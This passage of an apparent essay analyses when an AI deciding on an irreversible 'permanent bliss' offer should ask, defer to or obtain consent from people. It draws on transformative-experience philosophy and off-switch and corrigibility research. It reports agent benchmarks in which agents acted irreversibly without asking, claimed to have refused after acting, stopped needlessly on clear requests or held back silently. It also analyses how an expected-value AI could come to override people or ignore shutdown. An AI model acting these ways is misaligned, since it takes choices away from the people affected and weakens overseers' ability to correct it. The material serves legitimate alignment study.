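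The AI may still count these reports as evidence. If it assumes that the trial would have exposed a bad offer 80% of the time, a clean result raises its confidence that the offer is good to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 99%. At that level, it would go ahead even if a person who is 80% accurate said no. A trial that leaves out the feature in doubt can therefore be worse than no trial. It may still be useful in other ways, such as finding a malfunction, which the example assumes cannot happen.

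### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. People may suffer while the AI waits for an answer, and some may die. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes loses the opportunity altogether. An AI that considered only the irreversible effects of acting would be biased towards doing nothing.

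The value of waiting should account for these losses, which can be large enough to reverse the decision. For someone with a 30% chance of dying within the year, the delay factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 if death matters only because she would lose the offer. Waiting is then worth 44.1, slightly less than the 45 from acting now. A 30% chance that the offer will be withdrawn has the same effect.

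Severe pain changes the calculation in another way, because refusal is no longer worth 0. Suppose it is worth −200, as in the first section, and that a tenth of this falls in the first year. Waiting costs 20 in that year. A perfect answer is also worth less than before, because even a correct no leaves the person in pain, so the expected value with the answer is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85. Waiting is now worth

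−20 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 45) = 38.5,

and acting now is better. The balance tips when refusal is worth less than about −147.

So the objection holds for only some people. Waiting still has option value in both cases, because an answer might arrive. But irreversibility alone is not a complete argument for waiting; someone also has to estimate what people would lose by waiting and what they are likely to learn. The objection also weakens the case for a single decision that covers everyone. People with the most to lose from delay could go first, if they want to, while the others wait.

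### How AI agents treat irreversible actions

The models in Pochampally's study were less willing to act when nobody could undo the proposed action. Larger tests, in which agents had to carry out tasks themselves, gave less encouraging results.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version contains a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that makes going ahead wrong. To pass that version, the agent must not take the critical action and must openly refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always goes ahead or always refuses gets no pairs right.

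The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. The 19.4% failure rate on the action tasks is an upper limit on needless stopping, since some of those agents probably tried to act and got the steps wrong. Models with similar overall scores differed in whether they erred toward acting or stopping. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% of the action tasks and 79.0% of the restraint tasks, and was the only model to do better on restraint. Gemini 3 Flash, the most action-prone, passed 91.7% and 43.6%. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

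In 19.7% of the runs where they should have stopped, the agents acted without refusing. In another 17.8% they held back without saying so, which does no damage but leaves the user uninformed. The worst failure, acting and then claiming to have refused, occurred in 115 runs (2.6%), although GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of its runs on tasks that involved changing something. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when asking could no longer bring the reservation back.

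About half the tasks required the agent to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest involved only providing information. The models stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that didn't, so they were no more careful when they had to change something. This is a less direct test of irreversibility than Pochampally's pairs, because the two groups contained different tasks and many changes can be undone.

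Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, varied whether an action was reversible. In a typical task, a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", and two reservations fit. The cancellation tool's description states either that the action is permanent or that the agent can undo it with a second tool. The researchers tested 13 agents on both versions. Agents that had held back from the permanent action were more willing to take the reversible one. When the user first named another reservation that was unambiguous, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often.

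This fits the theory, which allows an agent to act first and ask later if someone can undo the result. But Zhao and colleagues count the action as legitimate only if the agent tells the user about its doubt while there is time to object. Of the 12 agents that acted after the search reported two matches, 11 mentioned the other reservation in at most half of those runs. In the permanent version, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation after the cancellation had gone through, when the user could no longer reverse it, in 63% of the runs in which it acted on two matches.

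The rest of the study used mainly permanent actions and varied what the search showed. The researchers ran 36 older agents and three of the newest models, and measured how often each acted without asking. (One older agent did not run the condition with a note.)

| What the search returns | Older agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
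| One of two matches, no warning | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row measures needless stopping, because the request is clear when there is only one match. The older agents failed to act in a fifth of these runs, and a few failed far more often. Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of the clear requests. The newest models failed to act in at most 4%. In the last two rows, every action is wrongful, since the agent knows there are two reservations and has not asked which one the user means. The older agents often acted anyway, while the newest models never did.

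General instructions to be careful worked only crudely for the older agents. Adding a line to the prompt that told them to ask whenever a description fitted more than one record reduced how often they acted on a count of two from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 agents then acted on no more than a quarter of the clear requests with a full listing, and only seven became careful in the right places. Extra reasoning worked better for gpt-oss-120b. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of runs in which it looked up the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted on a count of two fell from 95% to 3%. It still carried out 96% of the clear requests.

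The second row of the table is more troubling. Without a warning, the newest models cancelled one of the two reservations almost every time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this more to the search tool than to the agents, which had no reason to suspect a second match, but the consequences for the user are the same. In a simulated shop, two of the newest models changed the wrong customer's account in about a fifth of conversations when two customers shared a name and postcode and the search returned the wrong one first. An AI considering the offer of permanent bliss is in a similar position, because nothing in its evidence indicates that contentment people cannot leave may be different.

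## Questions about options nobody has experienced

An AI most needs guidance about options unlike anything in its evidence, but people may judge those options least accurately, because they learn much of what they value from experience. Someone who is 80% accurate about apartments and flights might be only 60% accurate about permanent bliss. In that example, an answer is useful only if it is more than 65.5% accurate.

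### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul made an influential case for this kind of pessimism in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) illustrates it with an example in which Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, including a trusted friend, but the friend adds that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one. Paul thinks that having a first child, emigrating or joining the military can be similar. Each can teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and permanently change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience that does both "transformative".

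Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, sets out the assumptions behind the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, and picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. In many big personal decisions, an outcome's value depends heavily on what it would be like for her to live it. Paul calls this subjective value, and it covers more than pleasure and pain.
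3. She works out subjective value by imagining herself in the outcome.
4. She cannot imagine an experience of a kind she has never had.
5. She therefore has no value to give the new outcome, and cannot compare it with the life she knows.

A choice is even harder when it would change a person's core preferences. Even if she could judge how good the outcome would be, she would have to decide whether to use the values she has now or the ones she would acquire.

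The argument also applies to refusals. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, holds that people who stay childless because of how they imagine parenthood are not choosing rationally either. By the same reasoning, someone who refuses permanent bliss because of how they imagine it is no better informed than someone who accepts it on that basis. But the argument covers only choices that depend on subjective value. Bykvist (2015), in a review also titled *Transformative Experience*, notes that Paul accepts other grounds for a rational choice, so someone could refuse Dracula's offer to make her a vampire because she thinks being one is immoral.

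### Three replies

Many critics reply that people can rely on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe. A person who knows this can rationally look. Bykvist likewise argues that someone deciding whether to become a vampire needs only well-founded probabilities about whether, and how much, she would like it, and doesn't need to know what being a vampire is like.

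Paul answers that people who rely on others' ratings are not choosing authentically, because they don't understand what they are choosing. That matters to them, but an AI estimating their values can work with probabilities alone. The AI can less easily dismiss Paul's point in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but that this is no reason to have one. If the change itself produces the approval, the approval is weak evidence that the change was good for the person who chose it.

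Permanent bliss is an extreme case of this problem. At first there is no testimony, and once people enter, they will report contentment whether or not the offer was good by the values they held before. Their reports, like glowing reports from a reversible trial, should not change the AI's probability that the offer is good by those values. Watching volunteers can therefore help only if the AI learns something besides how content they are.

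A different reply is that people can judge a new option by its known features. Someone who has helped to raise a younger brother, gone without sleep and been short of money knows a good deal about parenthood. Bykvist points out that Paul's afterword concedes part of this, since a person may need to know only the features that affect an outcome's value. Nobody has experienced permanent bliss, but people have experienced two of its features, being content and being unable to leave.

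Villiger (2021), in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, argues that a transformative choice can be rational when it is based on knowledge of the familiar alternative and general facts that hold for any experience. Gender transition is one of his examples, and McKinnon had already argued that it can be rational for someone whose present life is bad enough. A person in severe pain could use similar reasoning to justify choosing permanent bliss, but it helps less when someone's life is going well. Villiger also warns, in *Rational transformative decision-making*, that known features decide a choice most easily when the unknown part has a fixed range. The bliss example has such a range only because its payoffs are stipulated. In a real case, the AI would also have to justify the limits of that range.

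Paul suggests choosing for revelation, which means that a person asks whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Villiger reports that few philosophers accepted this solution. If the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Revelation also doesn't help someone choose between two new lives, and Bykvist says he does not care about this sort of discovery. For an AI, the more basic difficulty is that a person's stated wish to find out what an option is like doesn't show that the option would be good for her.

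### How inaccurate are people?

The 60% figure is an assumption, and some evidence suggests that accuracy does not fall with novelty. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, reanalysed studies that compared how happy people expected to be after an event with how happy they later said they were. They separated transformative events from ordinary ones such as football games. The average error, relative to the spread of people's ratings, was moderately large for both, at 0.71 for transformative events and 0.70 for ordinary ones.

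However, only four of the studies concerned transformative events, compared with 44 on ordinary ones, and another four might have given a different result. The studies also measured predictions of happiness, which is the one thing the bliss offer guarantees, whereas the AI is unsure whether people would count contentment without an exit as a loss. Better evidence is hard to get because researchers can seldom produce transformative experiences on demand (Crockett, 2026, *Transformative Experience*). Studies of psychedelic drugs are an exception.

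### When no answer would change the decision

Suppose that people judge options less accurately as the options become stranger, and that the value of their answers falls too. An AI that asks only when an answer is worth something would then consult people about fairly familiar offers but not about very strange ones. If people were only 60% accurate about permanent bliss, the AI would go ahead without asking anyone.

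This policy is alarming, but it shows only that one answer to one question can't sway an AI that is already 95% sure. Asking may still be useful. The case also doesn't refute the rule of maximising expected value, because what the rule recommends depends on the probabilities the AI supplies. The weak point is the 95%, because if people can't tell whether permanent bliss would be good for them, it is hard to see how their words and choices could make the AI so confident. The AI might have found a pattern across millions of lives that no individual could see, but then it should be able to identify the pattern and explain why it extends to a state nobody has been in.

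A small loss of confidence is enough to change the result. For any starting probability between about 87% and 93.75%, one answer at 60% accuracy affects what the AI does. At 90%, for instance, it refrains by default, but a yes raises the probability to about 93%, which is enough for it to act. Asking is then worth

0.90 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.10 × 0.4 × 1000 = 54 − 40 = 14.

If the 95% is well founded, the calculation favours acting, given the payoffs. Anyone who still objects must think the payoffs leave something out, or that the AI has no right to make this choice for someone else.

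### Asking something people can answer

A person who can't judge the offer as a whole may still be able to answer a narrower question. The AI could ask whether she would ever accept a change she couldn't reverse, however pleasant. She has probably made commitments that were hard to undo, and she may know how she felt about them. This question also addresses permanence, the source of the 5% doubt.

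Such a question will lead some people to reject an offer they would have been glad of. Suppose it leads people to reject 90% of bad offers but also 30% of good ones. By the earlier formula, the answer is worth 50 × 0.9 − 95 × 0.3 = 16.5, while the 60% accurate verdict on the whole offer is worth nothing. The answer would have some value as long as people wrongly rejected fewer than about 47% of good offers. These rates are invented, and the AI would need evidence that dislike of permanence in general predicts dislike of this particular state.

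Paul's idea of revelation suggests that the AI can also ask whether a person wants to discover a new kind of life or remain much as she is. Paul thinks that someone can reasonably turn down a transformation even if she would be happier afterwards, because she prefers her present self and its concerns. Her answer depends on what she wants now, so she doesn't have to predict how the new state would feel. The AI should include this preference in the payoffs. If remaining as she is is worth more than 45 to her on the example's scale, and the payoffs don't already count it, refraining is better even at the AI's own odds.

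People can also say who should decide. Someone with no idea what permanent bliss would be like may know that she wants the choice to be hers alone, or that she would leave it to her doctor. If the AI treats her reply as binding, it has moved from asking to deferring. All these questions are useful only if their wording does not push her towards one answer.

### Asking several people

The AI could instead put the original question to five people, each 60% accurate. Suppose for now that the offer is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and that each person's mistakes are independent of the others'. A majority is then right about 68.3% of the time, so following it is worth

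95 × 0.683 − 50 × 0.317 ≈ 49.0.

This is a little better than the 45 from acting without asking, but the AI can do better still. When three people say no and two say yes, the two yeses cancel two of the noes. The remaining no leaves the offer with a 92.7% chance of being good, which is above the 91% threshold, so the AI should go ahead. Four noes and one yes lower the chance to about 85%, well below the threshold. The best rule is therefore to refuse only when at least four people say no. This rule blocks about 33.7% of bad offers and 8.7% of good ones, and is worth about 53.6.

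These gains disappear if the five people are always all right or all wrong together, because their five answers then contain no more information than one.

| Rule | Value if mistakes are independent | Value if all five share one error |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 45 | 45 |
| Follow the majority | 49.0 | 37 |
| Refuse if at least four say no | 53.6 | 37 |

An AI that knew about the shared error would ignore the answers and get 45, while one that wrongly assumed the errors were independent would follow the rule and get 37. If the AI is unsure whether the error is shared, refusing after four noes is better than acting without asking only if the chance of a shared error is below about 52%.

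Paul's argument suggests that people would often make the same errors about permanent bliss. None of the five people has experienced it, and they may all picture an unusually good holiday instead. Asking more people like them would not solve this. The AI might do better to ask people whose mistakes are likely to differ, such as a monk who took lifelong vows, a parent and a former prisoner, though it would have to check that their answers did vary.

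### Requiring consent

All these calculations treat a person's answer as evidence. Under a consent requirement, the AI may not change her life in this way unless she says yes, however inaccurate it thinks her predictions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Akhlaghi's claim that there is a "moral duty not to interfere with the autonomous self-making of others" when they choose to undergo such experiences. The duty does not depend on how well they can predict the result. Akhlaghi is defending people who want to change, but respect for self-making also seems to protect those who want to stay as they are.

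Requiring a yes before the AI acts can lower the expected value. If the person is 60% accurate, the expected value is 57 − 20 = 37, which is 8 less than acting without asking, because mistaken refusals of good offers lose 38 and correct refusals of bad ones save only 30. At 50% accuracy, the loss rises to 22.5. Above 65.5%, there is no loss because the AI would have respected a no anyway.

These losses from requiring consent all assume that the AI's 95% estimate is right. If the true figure is 90%, acting without asking loses 10 on average, while acting only with consent gains 14. At 60% accuracy, requiring consent lowers the average result only if the offer's true chance of being good is above 93.75%. Giving up 8 when the AI's estimate is right seems reasonable in exchange for protection when it is overconfident. Someone who believes that people have a right to refuse would require consent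 even without this advantage.

Informed consent is usually said to require the capacity to decide, disclosure of the relevant facts, understanding, freedom from pressure, and the consent itself. When an option is new to a person, they may not understand it well enough to consent. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) examines this problem in therapy with psychedelic drugs, which can permanently change a patient's outlook after one session. Jacobs, whom Villiger discusses, concludes that patients cannot give informed consent to the transformative part of the therapy because they can't know beforehand whether it fits their values.

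If Jacobs is right, and the same standard applies to permanent bliss, requiring consent amounts to a ban. Villiger thinks patients can often meet the standard, because they may know that their present condition is bad and that the therapy is an effective way to change it, even though they can't imagine the experience. A person in severe and untreatable pain could accept permanent bliss on similar grounds. For someone with a good life, the AI would have to accept weaker consent. She could understand that she doesn't know what the state is like, that she can never leave it, and that she may be making a terrible mistake, and still say yes. Whether that is enough is a moral question that a better estimate of her accuracy would not answer.

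### Whose answer counts

So far the offer has been good for everyone or bad for everyone. More realistically, it would suit some people and not others. Suppose that out of 100 people, 95 would each gain 100 and 5 would each lose 1,000. If the AI puts everyone in the state, the total is 9,500 − 5,000 = 4,500. If each person decides for herself and judges correctly, the total is 9,500, and nobody enters against her will. If people judge correctly only 60% of the time, the expected total from individual choice falls to 3,700, so requiring consent again gives a lower total than putting everyone in the state, here by 800.

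When people can enter separately, each should therefore answer for herself. A neighbour's answer may be useful evidence of what she would want, but it isn't her consent. If she has a young child, entering also changes the child's life, and agreeing because she wants to discover a new state doesn't settle what she owes the child.

Disagreements are hardest to resolve when the AI can only change everyone or no one. In a population of 100, following the majority could permanently put five people into a state they would hate. Requiring unanimity lets anyone block the change, including people who are mistaken about what they would like. Even if the change would be good for everyone, a group of five people who each judge correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another, would all say yes only 7.8% of the time. A large population would almost never agree unanimously. Adding up gains and losses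 avoids this deadlock, but it assumes that benefits to 95 people can compensate for harm to the other five. Before assuming that, the AI should look for a version of the offer that each person can accept or refuse separately.

Some people, such as young children and those not yet born, cannot answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents who must decide whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, a device that provides a sense of sound. Surgeons usually fit one before the age of three, so the parents can't wait for the child's own view. Whichever they choose, the child may grow up unable to judge the other life. Permanent bliss has no such deadline in the example, so an AI can leave a healthy child as she is and ask her when she grows up. It can also keep the offer open for people not yet born.

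An AI considering a change that nobody has experienced should not count the approval it expects from people afterward. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether a rational decision should rest only on the preferences a person has beforehand. Pettigrew proposes giving weight to past, present and future preferences. If the AI gave enough weight to preferences that the change itself creates, it could justify almost any change that leaves people pleased with the result.

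Dementia is harder, because someone in its advanced stages will not be able to give a considered answer later. Her guardians can report what she used to want, but the Encyclopedia entry points out that if the illness has made her a different person, holding her to those wishes resembles holding her to a stranger's. If she refused permanent bliss while she was well but now seeks any comfort available, the AI has two conflicting answers. It could not determine which one has authority by predicting more accurately how she would feel.

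## Why an uncertain agent would leave the decision to a person

A consent requirement gives people the final decision, whatever the AI thinks of their judgment. Some researchers hoped that an AI that learns human values would not need such a rule. If the AI is trying to give people what they value and is unsure what that is, it seems to have its own reason to let them decide.

### The off-switch game

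The best-known version of this argument is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An AI's goal is to make the result as good as possible for a particular person. It is considering an action that is worth U to her, and she knows U but the AI does not. The AI moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the AI off.

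| The AI's move | Result if she would allow the action | Result if she would switch the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she never makes a mistake, so she allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then gives the same result as acting at once if the action is good, and avoids the loss if it is bad. Compared with switching itself off, the AI loses nothing by waiting if the action is bad, and gains U if it is good. The first theorem in the paper puts this in numbers. The gain from deferring, compared with the AI's best alternative, is the smaller of

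P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

Neither number can be negative. If the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly, both are positive and deferring is strictly best. In the bliss example they are 0.95 × 100 = 95 and 0.05 × 1000 = 50, so deferring to someone who is always right gains 50. A perfect answer is also worth 50. The theorem is closely related to Good's result about free information.

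The argument works only because the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning switched the AI off half the time, waiting would be worth half of 45, or 22.5, and the AI would do better to act.

Deferring is best even for an AI that is very confident, but the gain can be tiny. Suppose the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ above zero and standard deviation σ. The gain is then

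σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. With a mean of 1, the gain is about 0.40 at a standard deviation of 2, but only about 0.004 at 0.5. A delay that lost 1% of the action's expected value would cost 0.01, more than twice the gain in the second case. A confident AI therefore gives up almost nothing if it stops deferring, and a slight inconvenience is enough to make it stop.

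Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this approach and found that the AI did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the AI less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### People who choose badly

The theorem assumes that the person never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not.

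To allow for mistakes, they use a model in which a person errs more often when less is at stake. The probability that she allows the action is

1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

She is almost always right when β is close to zero and chooses almost at random when it is very large. When β is 1, she allows an action worth +1 about 73% of the time and one worth −3 about 5% of the time. The table applies this model to the normally distributed belief with a mean of 1.

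| Standard deviation of the AI's belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from deferring if she never errs | Gain from deferring if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.23 |

The person is equally reliable in all three rows of the last column, but only the least certain AI has a reason to defer to her.

Bell curves don't fit the bliss example, which has just two possible payoffs. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. The AI needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average worth if good and if bad, and the person's accuracy in each case. If her accuracy is q in both cases, deferring about permanent bliss is worth

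0.95 × q × 100 − 0.05 × (1 − q) × 1000 = 145q − 50.

This exceeds the 45 from acting at once only if q is above about 65.5%, the same threshold at which her answer becomes useful as evidence. Below that threshold, an AI that maximises expected value overrides her.

| Accuracy | Act at once | Ask, then decide | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 60% | 45 | 45 | 37 |
| 65.5% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
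| 80% | 45 | 66 | 66 |
| 100% | 45 | 95 | 95 |

By the AI's own estimate, asking a free question never makes the result worse, but deferring can, because the AI must then follow the answer. If answers are less than about 34.5% accurate, deferring is worse than never making the offer.

The more confident the AI is, the more accurate a person must be for the AI to defer to them. If the AI were 99.9% sure that the offer was good, it would override anyone less than about 99% accurate.

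Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a person's mistakes as the choices of someone trying to make things worse for herself, and that the AI in their model never learns her preferences. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person first reveals some of her choices, such as which risotto recipes she prefers, and may choose at random between options she can barely tell apart. The AI estimates her preferences from these choices before deciding whether to defer. Benavoli and colleagues still find that the AI has no incentive to leave its off switch alone unless it is uncertain about what she wants. Their objection doesn't affect the formula for permanent bliss either, since only the probability of a mistake matters for a single yes-or-no decision.

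An uncertain agent defers less as it learns what a person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that can, at each step, follow the person's order or do something else. If the second robot has a correct model of the person, it never does worse on average than the first, and it obeys every order only if she never gives a bad one. In simulations, the second robot obeyed less as it learned her preferences, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The more mistakes a person makes, the more she eventually gains from a robot that can disobey, though the robot also takes longer to learn from her.

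These results favour disobedience only if the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that described each action with too many or too few features. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had followed every order. Robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

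Suppose the AI in the bliss example describes a life by how content, healthy and sociable the person is, with no feature for the freedom to leave. If someone refuses permanent bliss because she could never leave it, the AI cannot represent her reason. It therefore treats her refusal as a mistake and overrides her, even though she is right.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, and for each one it checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would have chosen the same action. If the model often chooses differently, it probably lacks something important, and the robot goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when none were. They conclude that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

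The test is less useful for permanent bliss. Everyone who has made a choice so far kept the freedom to change course that the bliss offer removes. A model with no feature for that freedom could therefore predict all the earlier orders and pass the test, then fail on the first offer that takes the freedom away.

### People who know less than the AI

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth to her. An AI that could offer permanent bliss would probably know much more about the state than she does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference in knowledge can remove the AI's reason to defer, even if she reasons perfectly and the AI shares her goals.

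In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
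| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks for permission, her best policy is to say yes only when she has version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI can do better if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code then brings in 3 or loses 1, and she allows the newer code only where it works, which brings in 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

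The AI doesn't always defer more when the person knows more. In a second example, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI has code of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. She says yes only on 2.0, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two, and the average rises to 4/3. If the AI still asked every time, the average would be 7/6.

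This is because, under this policy, she can infer from a request that the code is type B. That was of little use when she couldn't distinguish 1.0 from 1.1, but now she can act on it. If the AI also asked about code A, she could no longer infer this from a request. But Garber and colleagues find that an AI can defer less to a better-informed person even if she infers nothing from being asked, so signalling is not the whole explanation.

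An obvious remedy is for the AI to tell her what it knows. In the first example, if it says which code it has, she can allow exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. An AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But if she can likewise tell the AI everything she has observed, it can make every decision itself without loss, so the payoffs are the same whoever decides.

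Partial communication can make an AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes its best policy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. This matters for permanent bliss because, if Paul is right, no description can fully convey what the state is like, so communication about it can only be partial.

In all these examples, the AI acts alone because that is better for the person on average. This would be reasonable if its information were always correct, but an AI that wrongly believes it knows more than the person does has the same incentive to act without asking.

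### Agents that doubt what they will learn

An agent will defer in order to learn only if it values learning. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an advanced AI might not. Designers may want an AI to give extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, and such an AI can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Even an ordinary expected-value agent may doubt that it will update correctly, because exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation in complicated situations. Neth's earlier work shows that an agent with such doubts can sometimes rationally refuse free information, though it does not show that such refusals would be common.

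Neth's other objection is more serious, because it applies even to an agent that reasons perfectly. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she prefers, there is a 90% chance she will say yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

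Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob misheard her or because she is deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. Rob should then book the hotel without letting Alice decide, although she is right nearly 99% of the time.

In the bliss example, the AI can defer to a person who errs far more often, up to about 34.5% of the time, because a bad offer there loses 1000, while the hotel can lose at most 10. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for deferral, but only if the AI knows the stakes are high. An AI that thought a bad bliss offer would lose only 10 would defer only to someone at least 99.5% accurate.

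Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's opinion. At an error rate of 2%, hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, while deferring to her is worth about 39.7. But Neth calls this "cold comfort", because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

Defenders of the off-switch argument can reply that Rob is right. Most of Alice's refusals are correct, but a correct one saves her only 5 on average, while a mistaken one loses her 45. So if Rob's beliefs are reasonable, she is better off on average with the booking. Neth accepts this but points out that it depends on Rob's starting beliefs. The off-switch argument was attractive because designers would not have to write down human values correctly. If they have to give the AI the right starting beliefs about those values instead, the task may be just as hard.

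Another reply is that such cases may be rare. Neth doubts this, since people often misreport what they want, and adds that even one case could matter if the action is irreversible. In an example he borrows from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the off-switch paper, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident and suspects that people's objections are unreliable, it goes ahead without asking.

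### Mistakes that the agent cannot see

So far the AI has at least considered the possibility that the action is bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when its model leaves out the truth altogether. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human–robot game described in the first section.)

An AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one. Half of all people would get 2 from the risky option, and the other half would lose 50. The AI doesn't know which kind of person it is working for. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the 1 from the safe option and the 0 from shutting down, so the faulty AI takes the risky option whatever the person says.

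With the other kind of person, that error costs her 50, and this happens 5% of the time. Even if she gives the best possible orders, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

An off switch does not help if the AI decides whether to obey it. Suppose engineers build in a rule that the AI shuts down when told to. The person can then order the safe option, and order a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one. This gives her 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

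The faulty AI remains uncertain about the person but has no doubts about its own reward formula, and the same mistake affects every possibility it considers. An AI that had never considered that people might object to being unable to leave would be in the same position. It would assign zero probability to permanent bliss being bad, and could not raise that probability even if everyone refused.

One reply is that a programming error could defeat any safety measure, including a shutdown rule. Carey answers that some measures need more parts to work than others. Deferral based on uncertainty needs a correct set of hypotheses, correct starting probabilities and a correct method of updating them. A shutdown rule could be a small, separate piece of code that engineers can check on its own. This seems right about obeying a shutdown order, although the rest of the system must also leave the rule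 in place.

*Human Control* (2023) shows that guaranteeing correct shutdown without such a rule can require strong assumptions. It proves that if four conditions hold, a value learner will shut down when it should. One condition is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Another is that the agent knows everything she has observed that bears on her choice, except the hidden quantity it is trying to learn. If the conditions fail, the agent might still shut down correctly, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

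### When the agent has learned all it can

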